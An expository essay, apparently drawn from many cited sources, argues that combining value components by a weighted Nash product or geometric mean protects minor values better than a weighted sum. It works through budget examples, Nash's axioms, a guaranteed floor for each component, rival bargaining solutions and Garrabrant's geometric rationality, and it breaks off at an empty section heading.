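# Nash bargaining and geometric means as ways to combine the components of value

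## Why a weighted sum can abandon a minor value

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, is a rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement. Each party has a fallback, the outcome it faces if the talks fail, and the rule selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Economists use it to model bargaining between people or firms. Other writers have applied it to a single agent, or a single moral outlook, that cares about several things and must choose one course of action. When the parties differ in importance, each gain is raised to a power, and if the powers sum to 1, the product is a weighted geometric mean.

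The more common way to combine several concerns is to weight each by its importance and add them up. This is simple and often sensible, but it can leave a concern of minor but real importance with nothing. The case for multiplying instead starts from that defect.

### A budget divided three ways

Suppose an agent cares about human welfare, knowledge and wilderness. Each of these value components has its own utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how well the outcome serves that component. The agent divides a budget of 1 among the three, and each component's utility equals the share it receives. Utility is therefore linear in resources, so the last dollar spent on wilderness does as much for wilderness as the first. The components' weights, or shares of influence, are 0.6 for welfare, 0.3 for knowledge and 0.1 for wilderness.

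To apply the weighted sum, the agent multiplies each utility by its weight, adds the results and chooses the division of the budget with the highest total. Splitting the budget in proportion to the weights yields 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while spending everything on welfare yields 0.6. Because utility is linear, every hundredth of the budget moved from wilderness to welfare raises the total by 0.005, so the agent should keep moving money until wilderness has none, despite its weight of 0.1. Knowledge also gets nothing, although its weight is three times as large.

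The allocation also changes abruptly as the agent gradually shifts weight from welfare to knowledge. The whole budget still goes to welfare when the weights are 0.46 for welfare and 0.44 for knowledge, but it all goes to knowledge if those weights are swapped. At an exact tie, every split between the two is equally good, and wilderness still gets nothing.

Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) gives an example of the same pattern in which the weights are probabilities. A robot can sit on a left or a right square, and it is unsure whether the correct reward function rewards turns spent on the left or turns spent on the right. If the left is even slightly more probable, the robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

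### Utilities, lotteries and the shape of the options

To interpret a weight, one must know what it multiplies. Decision theorists usually define utility through lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. If an agent's preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms of consistency, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, then each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how good the long-run future could be, measures the value of whole futures this way. If extinction has a value of zero, a superb future is more than twice as good as a middling one exactly when a coin toss between the superb future and extinction is better than a guaranteed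 middling future.

Preferences over lotteries don't determine a utility function's zero point or the size of its unit. The philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But changing the size of one component's unit can change which option has the highest weighted sum. If wilderness is scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and its weight stays at 0.1, a budget spent wholly on wilderness yields a total of 1, which beats the 0.6 from welfare. The whole budget then moves from welfare to wilderness, although no component's preferences have changed. So a weight of 0.1 in a sum is "low" only relative to a choice of how to scale the utilities, which the agent has to make separately.

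Each option can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the components' utilities. The feasible set contains every point that the available options, and lotteries over them, can reach. Lotteries make this set convex, so the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. For example, a coin toss between spending everything on welfare and spending everything on wilderness gives each of the two an expected utility of 0.5, which is the midpoint of the line between those options. The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where no component can gain without another losing. In the budget example, it is a flat triangle with a corner for each component, and it contains every division that spends the whole budget. Maximizing a weighted sum amounts to taking a plane tilted according to the weights and sliding it outward until it is about to leave the set. When the frontier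 is flat, the plane last touches it at a corner, unless the plane's tilt matches that of the frontier or one of its edges.

On a curved frontier, the weighted sum is less likely to abandon a minor value. Neth gives an example with two features of the world, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, under the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With equal weights, the best point is about 3.32 of each. With weights of 0.9 for happiness and 0.1 for beauty, it moves to about 4.17 and 1. Some beauty remains because the first unit of it requires giving up very little happiness. But once the weight of beauty falls to 0.05, the best point has no beauty in it. Armstrong concludes more generally that small errors in the weights have small effects on a curved frontier, but are likely to push the outcome to one end of a flat one.

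Real frontiers are probably not very flat for a household or a government, but Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect flatness at the largest scales. On a view that is linear in resources, each parcel of matter and energy contributes to the total independently of the rest. Some arrangement then has the highest value per unit of resource, and the best outcome repeats that arrangement throughout. They add that a view on which the value of the whole universe has an upper bound also behaves almost linearly, since anything humanity does is a tiny movement along a very long curve. Sharply diminishing returns within each component would protect minor values even under a weighted sum, but they may be absent when the stakes are greatest.

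### Why strong optimization makes it worse

Many people have lopsided priorities but do little harm, partly because they have little power to change things. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model this dependence on power in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They describe an optimizer as a process that starts with a probability distribution over outcomes and shifts it toward outcomes that score well on a target. At zero optimizing power the distribution stays the same, and as power grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up close to the best score. In one of their examples, the optimizer multiplies each outcome's starting probability by *e* raised to the power *k* times its score, where *k* is the optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

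In the budget example, suppose three outcomes are equally likely at the start: the whole budget goes to welfare, to knowledge or to wilderness. The weighted sum scores them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At *k* = 1, wilderness still has about a 26 percent chance of receiving the budget, down from a third. At *k* = 10, its chance is 0.6 percent. The weights are the same in both cases, but the stronger optimizer acts on them more thoroughly.

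The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* discusses a broader claim of this type, "value fragility", which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. For two agents, the claim is that if their values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimizes very hard will tend to be close to worthless by the other's values. The nearest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith finds is called "extremal Goodhart". Two utility functions may agree well over familiar options, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, where the agreement can break down. The best option by one function is then no better than a random draw by the other. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

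The argument applies to people as well as machines. Yudkowsky's examples include a future without boredom, which replays one ideal experience forever, and a future of people in experience machines with no contact with reality. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends hold views on which such futures would be fine. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who prioritize preventing suffering, share most of their intellectual habits, but classical utilitarians would find a universe of bliss optimal, while negative utilitarians would prefer an empty one. Human values might converge after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, though he also thinks that a great many people, given power over the future, would do far better than the fragility argument implies. Values can also diverge in this way within a single agent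 who is torn between moral outlooks.

The budget example supports fragility less than it may seem to. Suppose one agent has weights of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 and another has 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. Their optimal budgets have nothing in common, but the first agent's budget still scores 0.44 out of a possible 0.46 on the second agent's weighted sum, which is a small loss. A small difference in weights can lead to catastrophe only if losing a component altogether reduces the total value by more than that component's weight. Yudkowsky assumes this in the passage Carlsmith quotes, which says that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would reduce the worth of the future to nothing. No weighted sum has this property, because losing a component entirely subtracts at most its weight. If wilderness has a weight of 0.1, its complete loss subtracts at most 0.1.

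### A low weight is not an absence

Most well-known examples of fragility involve a component that is missing from the agent's objective, which is a different problem from a low weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the missing case. A person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and a machine optimizes an objective that includes only some of those attributes. The paper proves that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

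In Neth's example, an agent that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If both values are weighted equally, its total is 4.25, when 6.64 was possible. That is worse than leaving the world unchanged if it began with 3 units of each, and slightly better if it began with 2 of each. The agent that gave beauty a weight of 0.1 reached a total of about 5.17, so on that curved frontier a small weight is much better than none. On the flat frontier of the budget, giving a value too little weight and omitting it both leave that value with nothing, which makes the two defects easy to confuse.

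A different formula might protect a component that has a low weight, but no formula can protect one that was left out. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw this distinction in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with some humanlike values does not necessarily have all human values at a low weight. They imagine a superintelligence that has absorbed every human value except the taste for novelty, and so repeats the same best day without end. If they are right about how AI systems will turn out, a better rule for combining components would not help much, because some components would be missing.

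But a complete list is not enough either. Cross and colleagues study agents whose objective increases with every attribute people care about and differs from people's values only in the rates at which it trades one attribute against another. They show that any point on the Pareto frontier is the optimum of some such objective. Suppose people value 2*a* + *b* and the agent maximizes *a* + 2*b*. With a budget of 1 to divide, the agent puts everything into *b*, and people get a value of 1 when they could have had 2. In another of their examples, an objective that rewards a restaurant's agent for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction can still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely for volume. The theorem establishes that such bad objectives exist, but not how often training would produce one. Still, it identifies a problem that a different rule of combination could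 address, which is that the optimum can lie at an end of the frontier even when the objective includes every component.

### Multiplying instead of adding

One reply is that an agent at the end of the frontier may be where it ought to be. Armstrong defends the robot that stays on the left because moving between the squares wastes turns. So even someone who cared only about the right-hand reward, but did not yet know which reward function would turn out more probable, would want the robot to pick one side and stay there. He argues that such outcomes would be nothing to fear if values were linear. People recoil from them because they do not think a world with twice the friendship and no fun is as good as one with both. On this view, the mistake is using a weighted sum of linear utilities to describe values that do not have that form.

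Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a model of value that is closer to what people seem to have in mind. In it, the worth of a future may be the product of largely independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a very low score on one makes the total low. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. This is a bleak picture of how good futures are likely to be, but a product is attractive as an objective because an agent that maximizes it has a strong reason not to let any factor drop to zero. Neth reaches a similar idea by picturing the features of the world as agents who negotiate over fixed resources, and cites Nash for the idea that a good settlement would not leave the unrepresented features with nothing.

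The proposal is to treat each value component as a party to a negotiation. Each component has a fallback, the utility it would have if no agreement were reached, and together these fallbacks make up the disagreement point. A component's gain from an option is its utility in that option minus its fallback. The agent raises each gain to the power of the component's weight, multiplies the results, and chooses the feasible option with the largest product. If wilderness gains nothing, the product is zero however much welfare gains. So whenever some feasible option leaves every component better off than its fallback, the chosen option does too.

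## What the Nash rule computes and what it guarantees

Write *uᵢ* for the utility of component *i* under some option, *dᵢ* for its utility at the disagreement point and *wᵢ* for its weight. The Nash solution is the feasible combination that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

among the combinations that leave no component below its fallback. The restriction matters because two losses multiplied together can make a positive number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which option scores highest, so the agent can equally well maximize

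w₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + w₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + … + wₙ log(uₙ − dₙ).

In this form the rule is still a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of gains instead of the utilities. The logarithm rises steeply while the gain is small, flattens as the gain grows, and falls without limit as the gain approaches zero. Most of the benefit a minor value gets from the rule comes from that shape.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the equal-weight version for two people, assuming that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. In its main example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money, and each man has a utility for every item. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat but keeps his box, and Jack gives Bill his pen, toy and knife but keeps his hat. Bill then gives up 8 units of utility and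 receives 20, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, so their gains are 12 and 5 and the product is 60. If Bill also kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher total but a product of only 56. An unweighted sum would give that second trade the same score as one in which Bill gains 18 and Jack gains nothing.

### Four axioms and where the weights come from

Nash began with conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only the product meets all of them. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) presents these conditions as four axioms, and each can be interpreted for an agent whose bargainers are its own values.

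Pareto optimality requires the solution to lie on the Pareto frontier. An agent that can increase wilderness without reducing welfare or knowledge should do so, and hardly anyone disputes this.

Scale invariance requires that the choice not depend on the units used to measure each component's utility. The weighted sum fails this requirement, as the tenfold rescaling of wilderness showed. Under the product, with a weight of 0.1 on wilderness, the same rescaling multiplies every option's score by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, so the ranking doesn't change. The meaning of a weight in a product therefore doesn't depend on the units, as it does in a sum. This is an advantage for an agent comparing welfare with beauty, which have no obvious common unit. The agent still has to choose a fallback, and that choice can change the answer a great deal.

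The symmetry axiom requires equal gains when the feasible set looks the same from every party's side. Nash meant it to express equal bargaining skill. When the parties are values, it amounts to treating them as equally important, so an agent that cares six times as much about welfare as about wilderness has no reason to accept it.

The fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the one people argue about. It requires that if an agent selects an option from a set, and some of the options it passed over then become unavailable, it should still select the same option. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain bargain with many others available should be willing to agree to rule some of those others out. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence" because critics deny that the lost options are always irrelevant.

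To prove this for two parties, we choose units so that the option with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. Every feasible option then lies on or below the line where the two gains sum to 2. If one lay above it, the whole segment between that option and (1, 1) would be feasible, because the set is convex, and points on the segment close to (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. Next, we enlarge the feasible set to a symmetric one with that line as its frontier. Symmetry and Pareto optimality together require the rule to select (1, 1) from this larger set. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to select it there too, and by scale invariance the same option is selected in the original units.

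Without symmetry, only one step of the proof fails. The agent no longer has to choose the midpoint of the flat frontier and may fix another division, say 0.9 and 0.1. The remaining axioms extend that division to every other feasible set, where the shares become the exponents of the product. Kıbrıs therefore describes the weighted Nash rules as the class that satisfies the other three axioms. A component's weight is the share it should get of a flat budget. But the axioms do not determine which weights are right, and they even permit a weight of zero. An agent has to get its weights from somewhere else, and one proposal is to derive them by counting clones.

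Economists have also reached the product by modelling how people bargain. In the best-known model, two people take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each rejection multiplies its value by a discount factor. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that the first proposer gets two thirds of the pie when the factor is 0.5, about 0.526 when it is 0.9 and 0.5025 when it is 0.99. As both people become more patient and the factor approaches 1, the split approaches the equal-weight Nash solution. Anbarci and Sun (2012), reviewing such models in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, explain that unequal weights can come from differences in patience or in the chance of making the next proposal. These results help to predict what people will agree on. But when a single agent weighs welfare against wilderness, there is no exchange of offers, so the argument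 for the product rests on the axioms.

With three or more parties, another axiom can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of cooperation between agents with different values, favours the economist Terje Lensberg's condition of multilateral stability, which it describes as very appealing. The condition is that if some parties take what the solution gives them and leave, applying the rule again to what remains should give the others exactly what the solution first gave them. An agent with several values can then work out the balance between welfare and knowledge without revisiting its decision about wilderness.

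### The budget under the product

Suppose the fallback in the budget example is zero, so that each component's gain is its share of the money. The agent then maximizes 0.6 log(welfare's share) + 0.3 log(knowledge's share) + 0.1 log(wilderness's share). A little extra money for a component raises this score at a rate equal to the component's weight divided by its current share. At the best division the three rates are equal, since otherwise the agent could raise the score by moving money from a component with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. The shares are therefore proportional to the weights, and because both sum to 1, welfare gets 0.6 of the money, knowledge 0.3 and wilderness 0.1.

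The abrupt switch also disappears. When the weights of welfare and knowledge change from 0.46 and 0.44 to 0.44 and 0.46, only 2% of the budget moves. However, an agent that believes its values add linearly would get 0.46 instead of 0.6, almost a quarter less than it could have.

Wilderness survives because a component's marginal pull, its weight divided by its gain, grows without limit as the gain nears zero. At the solution all three pulls equal 1. If wilderness had only 0.01 of the budget, its pull would be 10, and at 0.0001 it would be 1,000, so a larger weight on another component can't reduce wilderness to zero. Under the weighted sum, the pulls stayed fixed at the weights. Harder optimization is also less of a threat under the Nash rule, because a stronger optimizer gets closer to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of closer to giving one component the whole budget.

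The rule in effect weighs percentage changes in each component's gain. Halving wilderness's gain is justified only if welfare's gain rises by at least 12 percent, whatever the starting amounts. Cutting wilderness's gain to a thousandth would be justified only if welfare's gain more than tripled, which is impossible when welfare already has 0.6 of the budget.

### Ranking outcomes with the same product

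Nash used the product to pick out one agreement, but it also ranks the other options. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed using it to rank outcomes for a whole society, even when nobody is bargaining, and called it the "Nash social welfare function". They measured each person's gain from an imagined state that is among the worst possible for everyone, and derived the product from axioms about how a society should rank its options.

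Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, considers which rules for ranking lists of positive utilities satisfy three conditions. People whom a choice does not affect should not influence it. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number should not change the ranking. Moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one should never make things worse if it narrows the gap between them. Only one family of rules meets these conditions and some technical requirements. Each rule adds up a power of the utilities, with the logarithm as the borderline case between positive and negative powers. The family ranges from the plain utilitarian sum to the "leximin" rule, which does as well as possible by the worst-off person, then by the next worst-off, and so on. Moulin regards the Nash product, which lies between them, as a sensible compromise.

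His rules treat everyone alike, but adding the weights of the budget example makes it possible to compare them on the same problem:

| What the agent adds up | Welfare | Knowledge | Wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × share | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight × square root of share | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Weight × logarithm of share (Nash) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weight × (−1 ÷ share) | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
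| Nothing: it maximizes the smallest share | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Wilderness gets something under every rule except the plain sum. Even the square root is infinitely steep at zero, so a minor value can get a share without a logarithm. The logarithm also makes the shares match the weights exactly and keeps the result independent of the units. If the agent multiplied its wilderness scores alone by ten, the square-root rule would in effect more than triple wilderness's weight. With the logarithm, the change adds the same constant to every option's score. Moulin's condition covers only the case where everyone's scale changes together, so rules other than the product also satisfy it.

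### A floor for every component

Let *Mᵢ* be the largest gain that component *i* could have without pushing any other component below its fallback. On any convex feasible set, the Nash solution gives component *i* a gain of at least *wᵢMᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is its weight. On a flat frontier with a fallback of zero, the gain is exactly *wᵢMᵢ*.

The proof uses the line that touches the feasible set at the solution. Let the gains at the solution be *g₁*, …, *gₙ*, and let some other feasible option, with no component below its fallback, have gains *h₁*, …, *hₙ*. Suppose the agent swaps the solution for a lottery that gives the other option with a small probability *t*. Each gain changes by *t*(*hᵢ* − *gᵢ*). Since each weight divided by the gain is that component's marginal pull, the logarithmic score changes by approximately

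t × (w₁h₁/g₁ + … + wₙhₙ/gₙ − 1).

This can't be positive, because the solution already has the highest score. So for every such option,

w₁h₁/g₁ + … + wₙhₙ/gₙ ≤ 1.

The options for which the left side equals 1 form a straight line when there are two components and a plane when there are three. This line or plane touches the feasible set at the solution, and the whole set lies on one side of it. At the option that is best for component *i*, that component's gain is *Mᵢ*. None of the other terms on the left side is negative, so *wᵢMᵢ*/*gᵢ* is at most 1, and therefore *gᵢ* is at least *wᵢMᵢ*.

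The flat budget is the worst case, in which every component gets exactly its floor. With a curved budget, components get more. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the weighted sum left no beauty once beauty's weight fell to 0.05. At the same weights, and with a fallback of zero for both, the Nash solution has about 4.12 units of happiness and 1.41 of beauty. Beauty's floor is 5 percent of its maximum of 4.25, or about 0.21, but it gets about a third of the maximum. Happiness is only about 0.13 units lower than under the weighted sum.

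The guarantee depends on convexity, and so in general on lotteries. Suppose two components have equal weights and the agent has only two options, with gains of (1, 0.1) and (0.05, 1). The products are 0.1 and 0.05, so the agent takes the first option, and the second component gets a tenth of its maximum, although the guarantee would give it at least half. If the agent may also randomize, the best lottery picks the second option about 47 percent of the time and gives the two components expected gains of roughly 0.55 and 0.52. Both components then get at least half of their maximum on average, but whichever option the lottery picks, one of them gets a tenth or less.

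At a weight of 0.001 the floor is a thousandth of the component's maximum, and on a flat budget the component gets exactly that. This may be a lot in absolute terms if the budget is a galaxy, but it is little compared with what the component could have had. Suppose welfare has a weight of 0.6 and wilderness a weight of 0.001. A 1.2 percent rise in welfare's gain is then enough to keep the product the same when wilderness's gain falls from its maximum to a thousandth of its maximum. With diminishing returns, a component can get a larger fraction of its maximum. If wilderness's utility were the square root of its share while the other utilities stayed linear, a weight of 0.001 would give it about one two-thousandth of the budget but 2.2 percent of its maximum utility.

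Joel Sobel proposed the equal-weight version of the guarantee in 1981, as an axiom for two-party bargaining now called midpoint domination. Under the solution, each party must do at least as well as it would expect to do if a fair coin toss decided who could impose their favourite agreement, subject to the other party's fallback. In 1983 Moulin proved that the equal-weight Nash solution is the only one that satisfies both midpoint domination and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anbarci and Sun extended this result to a biased coin whose probabilities are the weights, so for two parties the guarantee and the independence axiom together imply the weighted product.

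Their argument uses the touching line again. The line and the fallback enclose a triangle that contains every feasible option at which neither party is below its fallback. In the triangle, the average result of the biased toss lies on the frontier and coincides with the Nash solution, so no other point there is at least as good for both parties. A rule that satisfies the floor must therefore select the Nash solution from the triangle and, by independence of irrelevant alternatives, from the original set too.

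### Two other ways to protect a minor value

Other rules besides the Nash product also guarantee the floor. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) points out that most bargaining solutions satisfy midpoint domination, and it shows that for two parties these include the main rival to Nash's rule, which Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Their solution gives every component the same fraction of its aspiration, the largest possible gain *Mᵢ* that appears in the floor, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With *n* components, a fair lottery over their favourite options already gives each at least 1/*n* of its aspiration, so the common fraction is at least 1/*n*. An agent with unequal weights could instead make the gains proportional to weight times aspiration. The same reasoning, with the weights as the lottery's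 probabilities, then gives every component the same floor as the Nash solution.

The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, equalizes the gains themselves and makes them as large as possible, but it offers no such floor. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff. At a tariff rate of *t*, the Union's payoff is 2(1 − *t*) and the candidate's is *t*. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the Union 1, which is half of the most it could get, but the egalitarian solution gives each side two thirds. If the Union's payoff were 1 − *t* instead, all three rules would give each side one half, even though the Union's preferences would be the same. So an agent can use the egalitarian rule to combine welfare and beauty only if it has a basis for equating their units.

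Garrido-Merchán works through an example in which the Nash solution differs from the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. Two components with equal weights and fallbacks of zero divide a pie. One component's utility is its share *x*, and the other's is the square root of its share, √(1 − *x*). The Nash solution maximizes *x*√(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so *x* = 2/3 and the utilities are about 0.667 and 0.577. Each component's maximum utility is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the two utilities equal, as the egalitarian solution does. That requires *x* = √(1 − *x*), or *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0, which gives *x* ≈ 0.618.

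At 0.618, giving the first component another hundredth of the pie would raise its gain by about 1.6 percent and lower the second's by about 1.3 percent. The product would rise, so the Nash solution gives the first component more than 0.618. The second component has diminishing returns, so it loses proportionally less when its share shrinks, and the Nash rule leaves it with less of the pie than the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules do. All three give it less than half. Garrido-Merchán mistakenly attributes the difference between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky answers to a lack of scale invariance in the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which is in fact scale invariant. If the second component's utility were doubled to 2√(1 − *x*), the Kalai-Smorodinsky answer would still be 0.618, while the egalitarian answer would rise to 0.828.

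*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) rescales two-party problems so that each party's gain runs from 0 to 1, then finds the greatest possible distance between the points that two rules select. For Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, this distance is about 0.37. It occurs when the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, 1) and (0, 1), where Nash selects (½, 1) and Kalai-Smorodinsky selects (⅔, ⅔). The unweighted sum can be about 0.71 away from either of them. This happens on a nearly flat frontier, where the sum gives one party everything and the other almost nothing, while the other two rules give each party close to half. The choice between adding and not adding can therefore matter more than the choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, and it matters most on the kind of frontier that endangers minor values.

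### Lost options and new ones

Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted to replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other parties' aspirations stay the same. The Nash solution violates this condition. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65) when the feasible set grows, and calls this an idiosyncratic feature of the rule. The numbers fit a set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) that is enlarged by adding the option (0.8, 0.65). Both parties' aspirations are 1 in both sets. The new option has a product of 0.52, against 0.49 for the old solution, so the Nash solution moves there and the second party loses 0.05. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at (0.7,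 0.7).

That rule also behaves awkwardly when options it did not select are removed. In Steinerberger's extreme example, it selects (⅔, ⅔). Deleting every option that gives the first party more than ⅔ leaves that selection available, but it lowers the first party's aspiration from 1 to ⅔, so the solution moves to about (0.57, 0.86). The Nash solution is (½, 1) before and after the deletion.

Nash's theorem shows that maximizing the product is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives (removing rejected options doesn't change the choice). This rule is not monotonic, so no rule has all five properties. The egalitarian rule is monotonic and also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but its result depends on the units used to measure each component.

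Some economists have weakened Nash's independence axiom instead of rejecting it. Kensei Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains the long-standing complaint that the axiom holds the choice fixed even when shrinking the feasible set has changed the balance of bargaining power. He keeps the axiom only for cases in which all the parties have equal maximum utilities, both before and after the change. The class of rules that results still multiplies utilities, each divided by its maximum, but the weights depend on the option being evaluated. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are the two extremes of this class. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) weakens the axiom differently. Its rules may select several options at once, and the selection always includes whatever some weighted Nash rule would choose,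 so this change makes the rule less decisive without replacing the product.

Bargaining power belongs to people who can walk away from a negotiation, so it doesn't carry over to an agent balancing its own values. When an arbitrator divides something between two people, one of them may reasonably object to losing out because the opportunities improved. Inside a single agent, the move from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65) looks like ordinary choice, in which a better option turned up and the agent took it. Changing one's mind because a rejected option has disappeared is harder to defend, since no fixed ranking of the outcomes could produce that behaviour. Nakamura makes the related point that if a welfare function already exists, the criticism of independence loses its force and scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom. An agent that knew how much a unit of welfare was worth in units of beauty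 would have no reason to ignore that knowledge.

Someone who thinks each value has a claim on the agent, much as a person would, may still side with Kalai and Smorodinsky. But the floor limits how much a component can lose when options are added. New options can't reduce the largest gain available to a component, so its floor can't fall if the fallback doesn't change. In the example, the second component's floor is 0.5 before and after the new option is added, and its gain of 0.65 is still well above that.

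## Garrabrant's case for geometric rationality

Nash wrote his axioms for bargaining between two people, so an agent may doubt that they apply to its own values. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues for the same rule differently in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of short essays on choices where, in his view, people do better to multiply than to add. His main argument starts from two familiar ideas about fairness: maximizing everyone's total utility and helping whoever is worst off. Both require a way to compare the parties' utilities, which he doesn't think anyone has. The Nash solution is the point where the two ideas can give the same result without such a comparison.

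### One average behind several techniques

The ordinary expectation of an uncertain quantity is its probability-weighted average. To find the geometric expectation, one raises each possible value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ.

A fair coin toss between $50 and $200 has an ordinary expectation of $125 and a geometric expectation of $100. If the smaller prize were $0, the ordinary expectation would fall to $100 and the geometric expectation to zero. The Nash product is the geometric expectation of the gain to one of an agent's value components, drawn at random with the weights as probabilities.

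As with the Nash product, one can maximize the expected logarithm instead, but Garrabrant prefers the geometric expectation because its result is in ordinary units. The geometric expectation of wealth is in dollars, while it is hard to say what a "log dollar" is.

Besides Nash bargaining, Garrabrant counts Kelly betting, Thompson sampling and, arguably, Bayesian updating as geometric rationality. A Kelly bettor stakes the amount that maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth. Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Staking everything on heads gives the highest ordinary expectation, $120, but a geometric expectation of zero, because the gambler may lose it all. The Kelly stake is $20 on heads, which gives a geometric expectation of about $102. Garrabrant interprets this stake as the result of dividing ownership of the money between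 the two possible results. Heads owns $60, which goes on heads, and tails owns $40, which goes on tails. The $40 on each side cancels, leaving $20 on heads.

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines, by picking each with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. Maximizing a Nash product gives the same rule. Each machine has an advocate who wants it played, weighted by the chance that the machine is best, and the player maximizes the weighted product of the machines' probabilities of being played. Bayesian updating also maximizes a geometric expectation. Someone who gave sun, rain and snow probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and then rules out snow should move to 0.625 for sun and 0.375 for rain, which keeps their old proportion. These new probabilities have the highest geometric expectation, weighted by the old ones,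 as the probability left on snow shrinks to zero.

All of these techniques use the calculation from the budget example, which divides a fixed stock among claimants in proportion to their weights. But a good argument for one technique is not necessarily a good argument for the others. A Kelly bettor can be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, and so need not violate any axiom of decision theory, whereas an agent that ranks lotteries by the Nash product violates one.

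### The formal definition

Garrabrant's definition covers an agent that has to rank lotteries. Suppose the agent has several utility functions *u₁*, …, *uₙ* with values between 0 and 1, and gives them weights that sum to 1. Write E[*uᵢ*] for the ordinary expectation of *uᵢ* under a given lottery. The lottery's score is

E[u₁]^w₁ × E[u₂]^w₂ × … × E[uₙ]^wₙ.

An agent is geometrically rational if there is some set of utility functions and weights for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher weighted geometric mean of expected utilities. Only the average over utility functions is geometric, since each expected utility is an arithmetic average over outcomes. An ordinary expected utility maximizer is the special case in which one utility function has all the weight. Garrabrant considers the definition provisional and uses it in only one of the essays.

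Such an agent can prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. Suppose two components with equal weights both want a prize that can't be divided. Giving the prize to either one scores zero, because the other gets nothing, but a fair coin toss gives each an expected utility of ½ and scores ½. A maximizer of expected utility never strictly prefers the toss to both outcomes, because the average of their utilities can't exceed the larger one.

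### Two rules and their monsters

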